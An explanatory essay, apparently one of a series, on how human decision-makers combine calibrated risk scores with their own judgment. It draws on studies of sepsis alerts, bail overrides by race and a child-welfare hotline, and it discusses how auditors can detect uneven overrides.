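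Suppose a hundred patients have a calibrated score of 0.30, and the hospital treats anyone whose risk is above 0.25. A doctor can see that 20 of them look seriously ill, and those 20 have a risk of 0.70, while the other 80 have a risk of 0.20. A doctor who followed the score would treat all hundred, but one who correctly combined it with what they saw would treat only the 20. To do this, the doctor has to know how much of the patient's appearance the score already reflects. If the model has used the same signs of illness, the doctor will count them twice.

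Good scores can help in practice. A reader of Jessica's post cites a randomised trial in which a sepsis warning system cut the median time to antibiotics from 3 to 2.3 hours and very slightly improved survival. An overall result like this doesn't show whether staff responded equally quickly to alarms for every group.

Some studies have found that people respond to risk scores differently depending on the defendant's race. In an online experiment by Green and Chen (2019), participants who saw risk scores tended to raise their estimates more for black defendants and lower them more for white ones. Albright (2019) studied Kentucky, where the law made release without cash bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Judges overrode that default more often for black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

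Overrides can also narrow a gap. Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania and estimated that following the algorithm alone would have led to a 20-point difference between Black and white children in the share of calls investigated. With staff making the final decisions, the difference was 9 points. A smaller difference isn't necessarily fairer, because fairness depends on how often the children in each group were in danger. These studies didn't compare calibrated scores with miscalibrated ones, so they are evidence about how people depart from scores, not about how much calibration helps.

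Uneven overrides can undo the benefit of calibrated scores. Suppose a court's rule is to release anyone with a risk below 0.25, but judges detain 10% of white defendants with a score of 0.20 and 20% of black defendants with the same score. The court is stricter with black defendants, just as it would be if the scores were wrong. An auditor can find this only if the court records the score, the recommended action and the judge's decision for every case.

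The judges may have had good reasons for departing from the rule, but outcomes can test this only for people they released whom the rule would have detained. The auditor can check whether fewer of these people were rearrested than their scores predicted, and whether this is equally true of each group. If judges detained people whom the rule would have released, nobody learns what those people would have done.
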